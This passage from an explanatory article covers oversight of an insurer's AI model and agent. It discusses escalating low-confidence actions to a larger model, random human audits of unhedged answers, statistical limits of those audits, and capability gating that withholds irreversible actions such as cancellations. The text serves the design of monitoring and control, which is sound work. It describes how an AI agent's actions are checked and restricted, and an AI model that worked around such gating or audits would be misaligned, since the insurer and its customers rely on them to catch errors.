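Another option is to check each action before the agent takes it. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026), a smaller model handed an action to a larger one when its token probabilities were low. On similar household tasks, handing over about 15% of the steps raised the success rate of Qwen3-80B from 68% to 81%, roughly what the larger model, GPT-5.2, achieved alone (78%). Running all 400 tasks cost $16, compared with $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. But handing over steps at random already reached 77%, so most of the gain came from using the larger model, whichever steps it handled. Token probabilities were also a weaker signal when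 taken from the model's written reasoning instead of its chosen action. The study used neither hedges nor human reviewers, and people could not check actions at this pace for long.

### Auditing the answers that go out

The test result applies only to the period the sample came from. To keep the figure current, the insurer can send the clerk a few randomly chosen unhedged answers each week. This is the only part of the system that can find an error the model makes confidently every time, such as the one about rentals, before a customer does. The clerk also learns how often unhedged answers are wrong, which the normal queue can't show.

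Small audits take longer to reveal small problems than large ones. If 5% of unhedged answers are wrong, a weekly audit of 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and three weeks of audits have a 95% chance. If a model update raised the error rate to 8%, three weeks of audits would find about five errors instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The insurer should also decide in advance how many answers to audit before drawing a conclusion. Lin and colleagues point out that a test designed for a single look becomes less reliable if someone checks the result repeatedly. A manager who checks every week and stops at the first good result can get one by chance, even if the trigger is unreliable.

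### Rules based on the stakes

Testing can't provide enough assurance for the most expensive errors. If a wrongly cancelled policy costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the insurer should let the assistant cancel policies alone only if fewer than 0.1% of those decisions are wrong. Supporting that figure would take about 3,000 graded cancellations without an error. Few insurers will have that many, so it is simpler to send every cancellation to a person.

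For agents, the insurer can enforce this through permissions. Lin and colleagues describe "capability gating", which grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible actions according to their risk before the agent starts work. The insurer's agent might be free to look up policies and draft letters, but unable to cancel cover or issue a refund without a clerk's approval. This is cruder than judging each action by the model's confidence, but it limits the damage when that confidence is wrong. The hedge trigger can then handle medium-risk actions, where errors are annoying but reversible.

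### When to test again

A bound holds only while new cases resemble the graded ones. The insurer should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the reasoning setting, and whenever the assistant starts answering a new kind of question. It should also repeat the test when there are new policy documents, because an answer that was right in the last test may now be wrong. The audits alone could take months to show a difference.

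Rerunning the old questions is a quick first check. If the assistant used to hedge on 24% of them and now hedges on 12%, the old error rates no longer apply. They may not apply even if the share is unchanged, because the assistant may be hedging on different questions. Graders need to recheck any answer whose content or hedging has changed, and then grade answers to a fresh sample of recent questions.

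When the insurer launches a new product, it could have the clerk check every answer about that product until the clerk has graded 59 unhedged ones. If none is wrong, the insurer can switch to the trigger at any cost ratio up to 20. If one is wrong, the insurer should draw a larger sample rather than wait for 59 right answers in a row, because even a model with a high error rate will eventually produce such a run.
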